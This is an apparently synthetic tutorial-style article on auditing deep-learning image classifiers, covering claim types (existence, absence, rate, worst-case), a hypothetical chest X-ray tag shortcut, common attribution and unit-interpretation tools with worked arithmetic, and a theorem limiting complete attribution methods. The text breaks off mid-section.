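# Auditing deep learning vision models: what interpretation tools can and cannot establish

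## What an audit of an image classifier has to establish

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic using numerical weights learned from labelled examples. Because the resulting rule isn't written by hand, an auditor can't look it up. Researchers have therefore built interpretation tools that are meant to recover parts of it, including heatmaps that mark the pixels behind a prediction and synthetic pictures that strongly activate one component of the network. Someone who has to vouch for a classifier wants to know what it relies on, how often it fails and what it will never do. A tool that helps answer one of these questions may be useless for another.

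The network computes one number, called a logit, for each label and predicts the label with the highest logit. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) write the network as a function f: ℝᵈ → ℝᶜ, where d is the count of numbers representing the image and C is the number of labels. If an X-ray gets a logit of 2.1 for "pneumonia" and 0.4 for "no pneumonia", the network predicts pneumonia.

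Developers usually judge a classifier by its held-out test accuracy. They set aside a random part of the labelled images before training and afterwards count how many the network labels correctly. Because the split is random, the training and test images come from the same distribution, meaning the same sources in the same proportions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the resulting score as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future data from that distribution.

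### Why equal accuracy is not equal behaviour

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this by shape, by counting white pixels, or by position. Held-out pictures follow the same pattern, so all three rules can earn the same score on them. Separating position from shape requires a picture that breaks the pattern, such as a star at the top left.

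Position here is a spurious feature, meaning an image property that predicts the label in the training data but should not affect the classification. A model that relies on a spurious feature is taking a shortcut. Deciding which features are spurious requires a judgement about the task, and for medical images a doctor has to make that judgement.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equivalent held-out performance. Which model it returns may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. An auditor who has examined one model therefore can't assume the findings hold for another trained with the same code and data. The problem is worse when a spurious feature carries real information about the label in the training data. A model that avoids the feature then scores lower, so a developer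 who picks the highest-scoring model gets one that relies on it.

Shortcuts tend to become apparent under distribution shift, when the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of shift in *WILDS*. The images may come from new sources, as when a model trained on data from a few hospitals is used at others, or the sources may stay the same while their proportions change, so that a group that was rare in training becomes common.

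A backdoor is a planted rule that changes a model's output when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. It can cause errors without an ordinary shift in the data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how customers who outsource training can receive a network that does very well on their own validation images but misbehaves on inputs the attacker has chosen. If no test image contains the trigger, the test score does not reveal the backdoor.

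### A chest X-ray classifier and a hospital tag

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) opens with an engineer who receives a network trained to detect knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the radiographs. A chest X-ray version of her problem, with invented numbers, will illustrate every kind of claim an auditor may have to support.

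Suppose a company trains a pneumonia classifier on 20,000 chest X-rays. Half come from an intensive-care hospital where 90 percent of the patients have pneumonia, and half from an outpatient clinic where 5 percent do. Only the hospital's radiographers place a small metal tag in the corner of every image. A rule that used only the tag would be right on 90 percent of the hospital's images and 95 percent of the clinic's, or 92.5 percent overall, and it would score about the same on held-out images. At another hospital, where nobody uses tags, it would classify every patient as healthy.

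The company's actual network is less crude. Let L stand for the evidence it extracts from the lungs, positive if they look diseased, and let T be 1 when the tag is present and 0 when it is not. The pneumonia logit exceeds the other logit by

L + 3T,

and the network predicts pneumonia whenever this sum is above zero. So the tag changes the label only where L lies between −3 and 0, on lungs that look mildly healthy. On clear cases the network gives the same label with or without it. Nobody at the company knows this formula.

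### Fixing the claim before looking at the evidence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" to mean a methodical check of a whole organization. Someone qualified examines its records, technology and statements about itself, then vouches, on the evidence, that the statements are accurate or that the organization meets the relevant standards. For a single classifier, the useful core of this definition is an examination meant to support a stated claim about the model's behaviour to someone who must rely on it, such as a hospital about to buy it.

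The wording of the claim matters. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only when its criteria, its scope, the records needed to decide it and the decision rule are all fixed before any verdict. The work concerns software agents that send emails and call tools, but the requirement also applies to image classifiers. "Our classifier is safe" is too vague to meet it. "Version 2.3 does not use the hospital tag when it labels frontal chest X-rays of adults" comes much closer, but the auditor still has to define "use". In the formula above, the tag changes the logits on every X-ray but the label on only some of them, so a test on labels and a test on logits can give opposite answers about the same network.

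The claims that buyers and regulators care about fall into four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example for the X-ray classifier | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model relies on the tag. | For at least one X-ray, changing only the tag changes the output. |
| Absence | The model does not rely on the tag, or on anything outside the lungs. | For every X-ray in scope, changing the excluded features leaves the output as it was. |
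| Rate | The model mislabels at most 5 percent of adult patients at the buyer's hospital. | The probability of an error on a random patient from that population is at most 0.05. |
| Worst-case | On these 1,000 pneumonia X-rays, no mark in the border can turn the label to "no pneumonia". | The label stays correct for every input in the stated set. |

One sound demonstration is enough to establish that a classifier sometimes uses a particular feature, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray. A heatmap that highlights that corner supports the claim only to the extent that the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network actually computes. The auditor can test the claim directly by erasing the tag and running the image again. If the gap between the logits drops by three, and the erasure has left no new artefact in the corner, the claim holds whether or not the heatmap is faithful.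 The heatmap is still valuable, since without it the auditor might never have thought of the tag.

**Absence.** If an auditor makes a hundred heatmaps and all of them show the lungs lit and the corners dark, this does not establish that the model does not use the tag. If all hundred X-rays came from the clinic, T was zero throughout and the network's formula reduced to L, so a network that used only the lungs could have produced the same heatmaps. Auditors who don't know what to look for are ordinarily in this position. Adebayo and colleagues reproduce it in their tests by comparing explanations of flawed and normal models on images that lack the spurious signal.

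A random sample of all the X-rays can miss a rare spurious feature. If 1 percent of X-rays carried the tag, a random hundred would contain no tagged image about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A heatmap shows location, so it can also fail to reveal a spurious feature that is spread across the whole image. If the intensive-care hospital's scanner produced slightly grainier images, a network could detect the grain inside the lungs. The heatmap would then highlight the lungs and look reassuring, even though the network was using the grain.

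An absence claim requires coverage. For one named feature, the auditor can get some coverage by adding the tag to every untagged X-ray in a large collection and recording the changes. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious score as the probability that adding a signal moves the model's prediction to the associated label, among images that lack the signal and that the model does not already assign to that label. In their experiments, a model counts as "normal" if the score stays below 0.1 for each of three chosen signals. That is a sensible working threshold, but meeting it shows only a low rate for three listed features, which is much weaker than showing that the model uses no spurious feature.

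Sometimes the system's design provides the coverage. If the hospital's software crops the border off every image before the network receives it, no mark in the border can affect the output, and the auditor needs no heatmaps to show this. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that a convolutional network could not have used location as a shortcut in the stars and moons example, because it applies the same filters at every position. Such arguments are strong but narrow, since cropping removes the tag but not the scanner's grain.

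**Rate.** To establish an error rate, the auditor needs a random sample from the population that the claim names, correct labels for it, and a count of the errors. The auditor doesn't need to know the mechanism. The difficulty is the population, because an overall rate can hide failures in a small group. The tag-only rule scores 92.5 percent overall but misses every pneumonia patient at the clinic, because none of them has a tag and they are too few to lower the average much. An auditor who breaks the test results down by site and diagnosis (D'Amour and colleagues call this a stratified evaluation) would see this immediately. An explanation tool can suggest which groups to count separately, but it can't supply the count. The result can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to have a validity period, after which they lapse unless renewed, and for an X-ray classifier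 a new scanner may be reason enough to end that period early.

A **worst-case** claim covers every input in a set, including inputs that no patient will ever produce by chance. A patch of 20 by 40 pixels in the border, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, can be filled in 256 to the power of 800 ways, a number with more than 1,900 digits. Nobody can test them all, so support has to come from a mathematical argument about the network. The difference from an error rate matters because of backdoors. A trigger that never appears in routine images does not raise the error rate on those images, but it makes the worst-case claim false. A worst-case claim also differs from a claim of absence, because a model may ignore the tag completely and still miss a pneumonia, or use the tag and still be right on every image in the set.

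Zhao's rule for verdicts treats absence and worst-case claims as universal claims. A single authenticated exception contradicts such a claim, but supporting it requires evidence that covers every case in scope. An auditor who has neither, for example one with only a hundred clean heatmaps, has to report the claim as undecidable and name the missing evidence.

### One prediction, one unit, one model

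Interpretation tools also differ in what they explain. A heatmap concerns one prediction, such as the label given to a particular X-ray. Other tools describe one unit (a single neuron or channel in the network), for example as responding to the edges of ribs. An explanation of the whole model would have to give the rule that maps any image in scope to its logits. People easily mistake the smaller explanations for the larger one, partly because a few dozen heatmaps or unit descriptions that all make medical sense feel like an understanding of the network.

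Suppose a small network implements the X-ray formula with 99 units that together compute L and one more that supplies the 3T. An auditor who correctly describes the 99 has explained 99 percent of the units and can reproduce the network's output exactly on every untagged image, but has missed the unit that makes the network depend on the tag. Examining the most active units first may make this unit easier to miss, because a unit that responds only to a rare tag or a backdoor trigger can be inactive on nearly every image the auditor tries.

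Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake the abstraction error: treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis as sufficient to judge the whole. They describe a related "completeness problem", the difficulty of confirming that nothing material has been left out. They are writing about companies that might withhold a training run or an internal system from their auditors. An auditor of a neural network faces much the same difficulty, even without deliberate concealment, because a list of explained parts does not by itself show that the unexplained rest is harmless. This hardly matters for an existence claim. If the auditor finds the one unit that responds to the tag, and switching it off changes the logits, that establishes the claim even if the other 99 units remain unexplained.

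### What the auditor can get at

What an auditor can try to establish depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only run the model on chosen inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the network's weights, the activations that an image produces in each layer, and the gradients, which measure how a tiny change in a pixel or unit affects a logit.

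An auditor needs only black-box access to measure an error rate, or to erase a tag from an image and run it again. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum an auditor should have, because the outputs are evidence about the actual system under audit. Describing units and making gradient-based heatmaps require white-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add another category, outside-the-box access, which covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Outside-the-box access might be the quickest route in the hospital case. An auditor with the 20,000 training images and a record of where each came from could find the link between tag and diagnosis with a simple table, and would then know which feature to test in the network.

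## How interpretation tools produce their explanations

An auditor who can't get a company's training records has to examine the network itself. A feature attribution gives each pixel or region of one image a score for its part in one prediction. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map. Other tools describe a unit or a direction inside the network, and a few work with the training images or with altered copies of the test image. The outputs of different tools can look alike, so an auditor needs to know what quantity each one computes.

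### From gradients to Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduce it by starting with a linear classifier. If the logit for a label were a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but very close to a given image I₀ it behaves almost like one, with the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels as the weights. Software computes all of these derivatives in a single backward pass through the network, the same method used in training. For the heatmap, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and, in a colour image, keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the logit most.

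A feature's gradient can be zero even when the model's output depends entirely on that feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

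Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of any signal. For image classifiers they suggest a black picture. The method blends gradually from the baseline to the image, takes the gradient at every blend, and adds the gradients up. The attribution for pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the output under study and α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all image). In practice a computer replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced blends. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 of them usually bring the result within 5 percent.

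The scores have a property called completeness. They add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

This gives the auditor a simple check on the arithmetic, since a sum that is far off means the computer used too few blends. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) state the property more generally, for a baseline that can be a collection of images. The attributions must then add up to the output for x minus the average output over the collection.

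Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline whose score is close to zero and which contains nothing recognizable, and they note that an image of pure noise would also qualify. The choice directly affects the map. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets a score of exactly zero whatever the network does with it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This may matter on a chest X-ray, where air looks dark.

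### A worked example with two features

A function with two inputs can show how the gradient and Integrated Gradients differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ and take the point (2, 3), where the output is 6. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, so the gradient is (3, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the output, and raising x₂ by the same amount adds 0.02.

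For Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0), the blends are the points (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to x₁ at each blend is 3α, which averages 1.5 over the path. Multiplying by 2, the distance x₁ has moved from the baseline, gives 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The attributions, (3, 3), add up to 6, as completeness requires when f(0, 0) = 0.

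The gradient therefore ranks x₁ above x₂, while Integrated Gradients ranks them equal. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. The gradient gives the effect of a small change at (2, 3), while Integrated Gradients divides the whole rise from 0 to 6 between the inputs. An auditor may also want to know what happens if a feature disappears. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6, from 6 to 0, so the two reductions add up to 12. Neither input produces any output without the other, so a complete method has to divide their joint 6 by some rule.

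Moving the baseline changes the ranking again. From a baseline of (1, 1), where the output is 1, the same calculation gives 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so x₂ now ranks higher. The two values still correctly add up to the change in output from the baseline, which is 5.

The equal split from (0, 0) follows a general rule. When the function is a product of powers and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. For x₁² × x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 12 and the scores are 8 and 4. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that the method's behaviour on such products, together with a continuity condition, is enough to distinguish it from other attribution methods. They give new characterizations partly because other researchers had found counterexamples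 to the original claims that Integrated Gradients was unique.

### Scoring regions instead of pixels

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, produces a much coarser map. A convolutional network keeps a rough layout of the picture in its inner layers, where each channel is a grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer. It takes the gradient of the chosen label's logit with respect to every cell of a channel's grid Aᵏ and averages these gradients into one weight, αₖ. It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, and drops the negative values:

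map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

Suppose there are only two channels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with activations of 4 and 5 scores 2 − 1 = 1 and is highlighted on the map. A cell with activations of 1 and 5 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those cells probably belong to other labels. The map for "dog" can therefore differ from the map for "cat" on the same photograph.

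In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the Grad-CAM map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so software has to enlarge it before laying it over the picture. For finer detail, they multiply the map by the output of guided backpropagation, which Denain and Steinhardt describe as a variant of the gradient that passes only non-negative gradients back through each ReLU. The result is called Guided Grad-CAM.

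With only black-box access, an auditor can still cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls. LIME extends this idea to many patches at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They then make many copies of the picture with random selections of superpixels greyed out, and run each copy through the classifier. Finally they fit a simple weighted sum g that predicts the classifier's score from a list of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a superpixel is intact and 0 means that it is grey. The fit minimizes

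Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. A limit on the number of superpixels with non-zero weights keeps the explanation readable. Ribeiro and colleagues used a limit of ten when they explained Google's Inception network, at about ten minutes per prediction on the hardware of the time.

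LIME can find only what its chosen patches can express, so *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, treats segmentation as a separate step before the altered copies and the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent patches cannot express that rule, nor could it express a rule based on the grain from the intensive-care hospital's scanner.

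SHAP also switches features on and off, but it derives its scores from the Shapley value, a formula that game theorists devised for sharing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For M features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

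where S runs over every set of features that leaves i out, and f(S) is the expected output when the model "knows" only the features in S. Put more simply, the features arrive one at a time in a random order, and φᵢ is the average change when feature i arrives. The scores add up to the output minus the average output, so SHAP is complete too, though Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy.

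For x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), with zero standing in for a missing input, the inputs can be added in two orders. If x₁ is added first, it contributes 0 and x₂ then contributes 6. In the other order, x₂ contributes 0 and x₁ contributes 6, so each input averages 3, the same score that Integrated Gradients gives. The two methods can disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) and a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path, whereas averaging over the orders gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

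Calculating the scores exactly for an image with 50 superpixels would involve 2⁵⁰ sets of superpixels, about a quadrillion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the scores from a sample of these sets, using the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. It gives the most weight to copies of the image that keep nearly all of the superpixels or hardly any.

The X-ray network shows how much an explanation depends on what the X-ray is compared with. If we treat L and T as the network's two inputs, the gap between the logits is L + 3T. The gradient for T is 3 on every X-ray. Integrated Gradients with an untagged baseline gives T a score of 3 on a tagged X-ray and 0 on an untagged one. For a weighted sum of independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score is the weight times the input's distance from its average. T averages 0.5 over the company's training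 images, so the tag gets 1.5 where it is present and −1.5 where it is missing. (L and T are not independent here, since the hospital's patients are sicker, but software often treats inputs as independent to keep the calculation manageable.) SHAP could therefore draw attention to the tag even on a clinic X-ray, as long as the comparison images include some from the hospital. If they all came from the clinic, the average of T would be 0, and so would the tag's score on that X-ray.

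A real network has to compute T from pixels. Until enough bright pixels appear in the corner, its tag detector may well stay at zero, in which case a gradient heatmap of an untagged corner would be blank.

### Describing units

Feature visualization, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Don't trust your eyes*, concerns what a unit is sensitive to in general, not one prediction. Training changes a network's weights, whereas this method keeps them fixed and changes the image. Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and use derivatives to adjust the pixels step by step, increasing the activation of a chosen neuron at one position, a whole channel or an entire layer. The result is a synthetic image that strongly activates the chosen unit.

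The logits are units too, and Simonyan and colleagues use them to make a picture of a whole label. They search for the image I that maximizes

S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where the second term penalizes large pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They maximize the logit and not the probability that the network computes from it, because a search can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of other labels. Such searches need restraints of this kind if the picture is to be recognizable. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretability, points out that adversarial examples, images altered so that a network mislabels them, also come from maximizing a unit's activation. One difference is the starting image.

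Another version, the caricature, is made for a particular input. The auditor runs an image x through the network, records its activations f_ℓ(x) at layer ℓ, and searches for a new image x′ that maximizes the inner product ⟨f_ℓ(x′), f_ℓ(x)⟩. The resulting image exaggerates the features of x that the layer represents. Denain and Steinhardt ran the search for 512 steps per caricature.

An auditor can avoid synthetic pictures by running a large collection of real images through the network and sorting them by how strongly they activate the unit. An online viewer for the Inception V1 network, on pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, is designed to show each neuron's top ten images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, with a crop of the region most responsible for the activation beside each image. The auditor then guesses what the images have in common. A unit has a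 top ten even if none of the images activates it much.

Network Dissection replaces the guess with a measurement. Bau and colleagues, who introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017), assembled a dataset called Broden in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where colours, textures, objects and other concepts appear. The procedure runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation grid. It keeps only the strongest responses, the top 0.5 percent of the unit's activations across the dataset according to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. This gives a mask, a set of pixels where the unit is "on", which the procedure compares with the marked pixels for each concept:

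IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either).

Suppose the unit's masks cover 200,000 pixels across the dataset, windows cover 300,000, and 100,000 pixels are in both. The union has 400,000 pixels, so the score is 100,000/400,000, or 0.25. The usual threshold is 0.04, and a unit may pass it for several concepts. The unit then takes the label of the concept with the highest score, according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022).

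The label can only be a concept that somebody has marked. *Network Dissection* warns that a unit that detects a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however cleanly it responds to that concept. To find a unit that detects the hospital tag, an auditor would first have to outline the tags on a set of X-rays. A match would show that the unit responds where the tags are, but not whether it affects the diagnosis.

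### Directions in activation space

A network may also represent a concept as a pattern of activation across many units. If a layer's m activations are treated as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space, such a pattern is a direction in that space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The analyst supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. Some of the paper's concept sets had only 30 images. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the layer's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples.

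The next step measures whether moving in that direction would raise the logit for a label k. If h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the logit, and f_ℓ(x) are the activations for image x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f_ℓ(x)) · v.

With two units, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small move towards the concept raises the logit. TCAV repeats this for all the images X_k that carry label k and reports the share with a positive result:

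TCAV score = |{x ∈ X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|.

A score of 0.8 for stripes and "zebra" would mean that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit on 80 percent of the zebra pictures, not that stripes account for 80 percent of the prediction, because the score counts only the sign of each sensitivity. If a layer of the X-ray network held T as a separate coordinate and the concept vector pointed exactly along it, the score for the tag and "pneumonia" would be 1, even if the network's formula were L + 0.003T. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use a measure that accounts for the size of each sensitivity.

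Even an arbitrary set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the training many times, typically 500, with fresh random images, and testing whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. The concept examples also need checking. Nine in ten of the company's tagged X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, so a vector trained to separate them from random X-rays could partly point towards disease. An auditor could instead train the vector to separate tagged X-rays from the same X-rays with the tag erased, because Kim and colleagues also allow comparisons between two chosen sets.

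TCAV requires the analyst to name the concept. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without any labelled examples. It is a second network, trained on the activation vectors h that many images produce in one layer of the classifier. It converts each h into a longer list of numbers a, which researchers call features, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

a = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂a + b₂.

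Training adjusts the two weight matrices and the two offsets to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity, so that only a few features are active for any one image. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in activation space. Developers usually hold the columns to a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking a and enlarging W₂ to match.

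λ controls how much detail the description keeps. Take h = (2, 1) and two features whose directions are the two axes, with no offset. At λ = 0.1, the code that minimizes the loss is (1.95, 0.95), which nearly reproduces h. At λ = 2, it is (1, 0), so the weaker feature is missing from the description although it is still present in the classifier.

A trained autoencoder produces thousands of unlabeled features. People name each one by looking at the images that activate it most, as they do for single units. To test whether the classifier uses a feature, the auditor can subtract its contribution from h, pass the altered activations through the remaining layers and see how the logits change.

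### Training images and altered images

Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on one prediction. In principle an auditor could delete a training image, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes, but doing that 20,000 times would be absurdly expensive. Koh and Liang (2017) estimate the result from derivatives instead. If g is the gradient of the loss (the error measure that training minimizes) on the test image with respect to the network's weights, gᵢ is the same gradient for training image i, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and n is the number of training images, then deleting image i changes the test loss by approximately

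(1/n) × gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

A large positive number means that the training image helped the network get this case right. If the most helpful images for a pneumonia prediction all had a metal tag in the corner, the auditor could test whether the network relies on the tag.

A counterfactual image differs from the original in one respect, and the auditor compares the model's outputs for the two images. The auditor can choose the change, for example by erasing the tag. Or a program can search for a small change that flips the model's label, often using an image generator to keep the result realistic. The auditor then has to work out what changed.

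### What each output could support

The table lists the strongest claim each tool's output could support if the tool worked as intended. Most entries are existence claims. The table includes no absence or worst-case claims because none of these tools provides enough coverage to support them.

| Tool | What it explains | Access needed | Claim it could at best support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One logit for one image | White-box | Existence: a tiny change to this pixel would move the logit |
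| Integrated Gradients | The difference between one image's output and a baseline's | White-box | Existence: the output depends on this pixel somewhere between baseline and image |
| Grad-CAM | One logit for one image, by region | White-box | Existence, once an edit to the region confirms it |
| LIME | One score near one image, by superpixel | Black-box | Existence, once greying out the superpixel confirms it |
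| SHAP | The difference between one output and an average output | Black-box, plus comparison images | Existence: adding this feature changes the output in at least one combination |
| Feature visualization | One unit, layer or logit | White-box | Existence: this pattern activates the unit |
| Top dataset images | One unit | White-box, plus an image collection | Existence: these real images activate the unit |
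| Network Dissection | One unit | White-box, plus images with marked concepts | Existence: the unit responds where the concept appears |
| TCAV | One label's sensitivity to one concept | White-box, plus example images | Existence: moving towards the concept raises the logit on some images with that label |
| Sparse autoencoder | The activations of one layer | White-box, plus many images | Existence, once removing a feature changes the logits |
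| Influence functions | One prediction's dependence on training images | White-box, plus the training data | A lead towards an existence claim, which an edit to the image can test |
| Counterfactual image | The effect of one change to one image | Black-box; some generators also need gradients | Existence; also the rate at which an edit changes the label, if the auditor repeats it on a random sample |

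## What mathematical theory says explanations cannot determine

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete methods can be useless for determining how the output would change if one feature of the image changed a little, which auditors often want to know. The problem can occur even for a function with a single input.

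### Same score, opposite behaviour

Suppose an auditor uses a baseline of 0 and wants to know how a model behaves within 0.2 of the input x = 1, between 0.8 and 1.2. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B starts at 0 and rises with a slope of 2 until x = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with a slope of −2.

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). For model A this is 1 − 0 = 1. Model B's output at x = 1 is 1.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1, so its attribution is also 1. Yet as x increases from 0.8 to 1.2, model A's output rises while model B's falls. An auditor who takes a positive score to mean that a small increase in the feature raises the output would be right about A and wrong about B.

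A score of zero can also be misleading. Suppose model C starts at 1, falls steadily to 0.8 at x = 0.8, and then rises with a slope of 1. Its output is 1 both at the start and at x = 1, so its attribution is 0, even though it is identical to model A between x = 0.8 and x = 1.2.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Attribution | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
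| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |

All three attributions are correct, but they measure the change from the baseline, not the slope at the input.

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting an explanation as a hypothesis test. For the chest X-ray classifier, the null hypothesis might be that slightly changing a pixel in the tag's corner leaves the output the same, and the alternative that it changes the output by at least a stated amount. The auditor applies a rule to the attributions alone, which gives a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Any such rule is allowed, including one that uses randomness.

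The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when the hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over every model the auditor regards as possible:

Spec = the lowest probability of keeping the null, over all models that satisfy it,

Sens = the lowest probability of rejecting the null, over all models that satisfy the alternative.

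An auditor who ignores the heatmap and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each. One who always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Any such guessing gives Spec = 1 − Sens. The theorem is that, for every complete and linear attribution method and every rule,

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens.

In the worst case, no way of reading the feature scores beats guessing. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

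One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. A black baseline image meets this condition for any pixel clearly brighter than black. The theorem doesn't apply to a pixel that is already black, but Integrated Gradients automatically gives such a pixel a score of zero, which doesn't help the auditor either.

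The other assumption is that the possible models are varied enough to include ones that show either of the two behaviours inside the neighbourhood and continue piecewise linearly outside it. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this, since they can reproduce any continuous piecewise linear function.

The proof generalises models A and B by showing that a model can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with any score. For a model that depends on one feature only, completeness fixes the score as the model's output at x minus its average output over the baseline. Tilting a straight piece of the function outside the neighbourhood changes that average without changing anything inside, so some tilt produces the chosen score. One model can therefore satisfy the null hypothesis and another the alternative, with both scoring zero for every feature. Their heatmaps are identical, so any rule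 must treat them alike. If it rejects the null hypothesis with probability p, it is right about the first model with probability 1 − p and about the second with probability p. The rule's worst-case probabilities of being right under each hypothesis can't be higher than these, so they add up to at most 1.

### Beyond the worst case

An auditor could reasonably object that training does not produce the worst possible model. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a calculation for an average model and a set of experiments.

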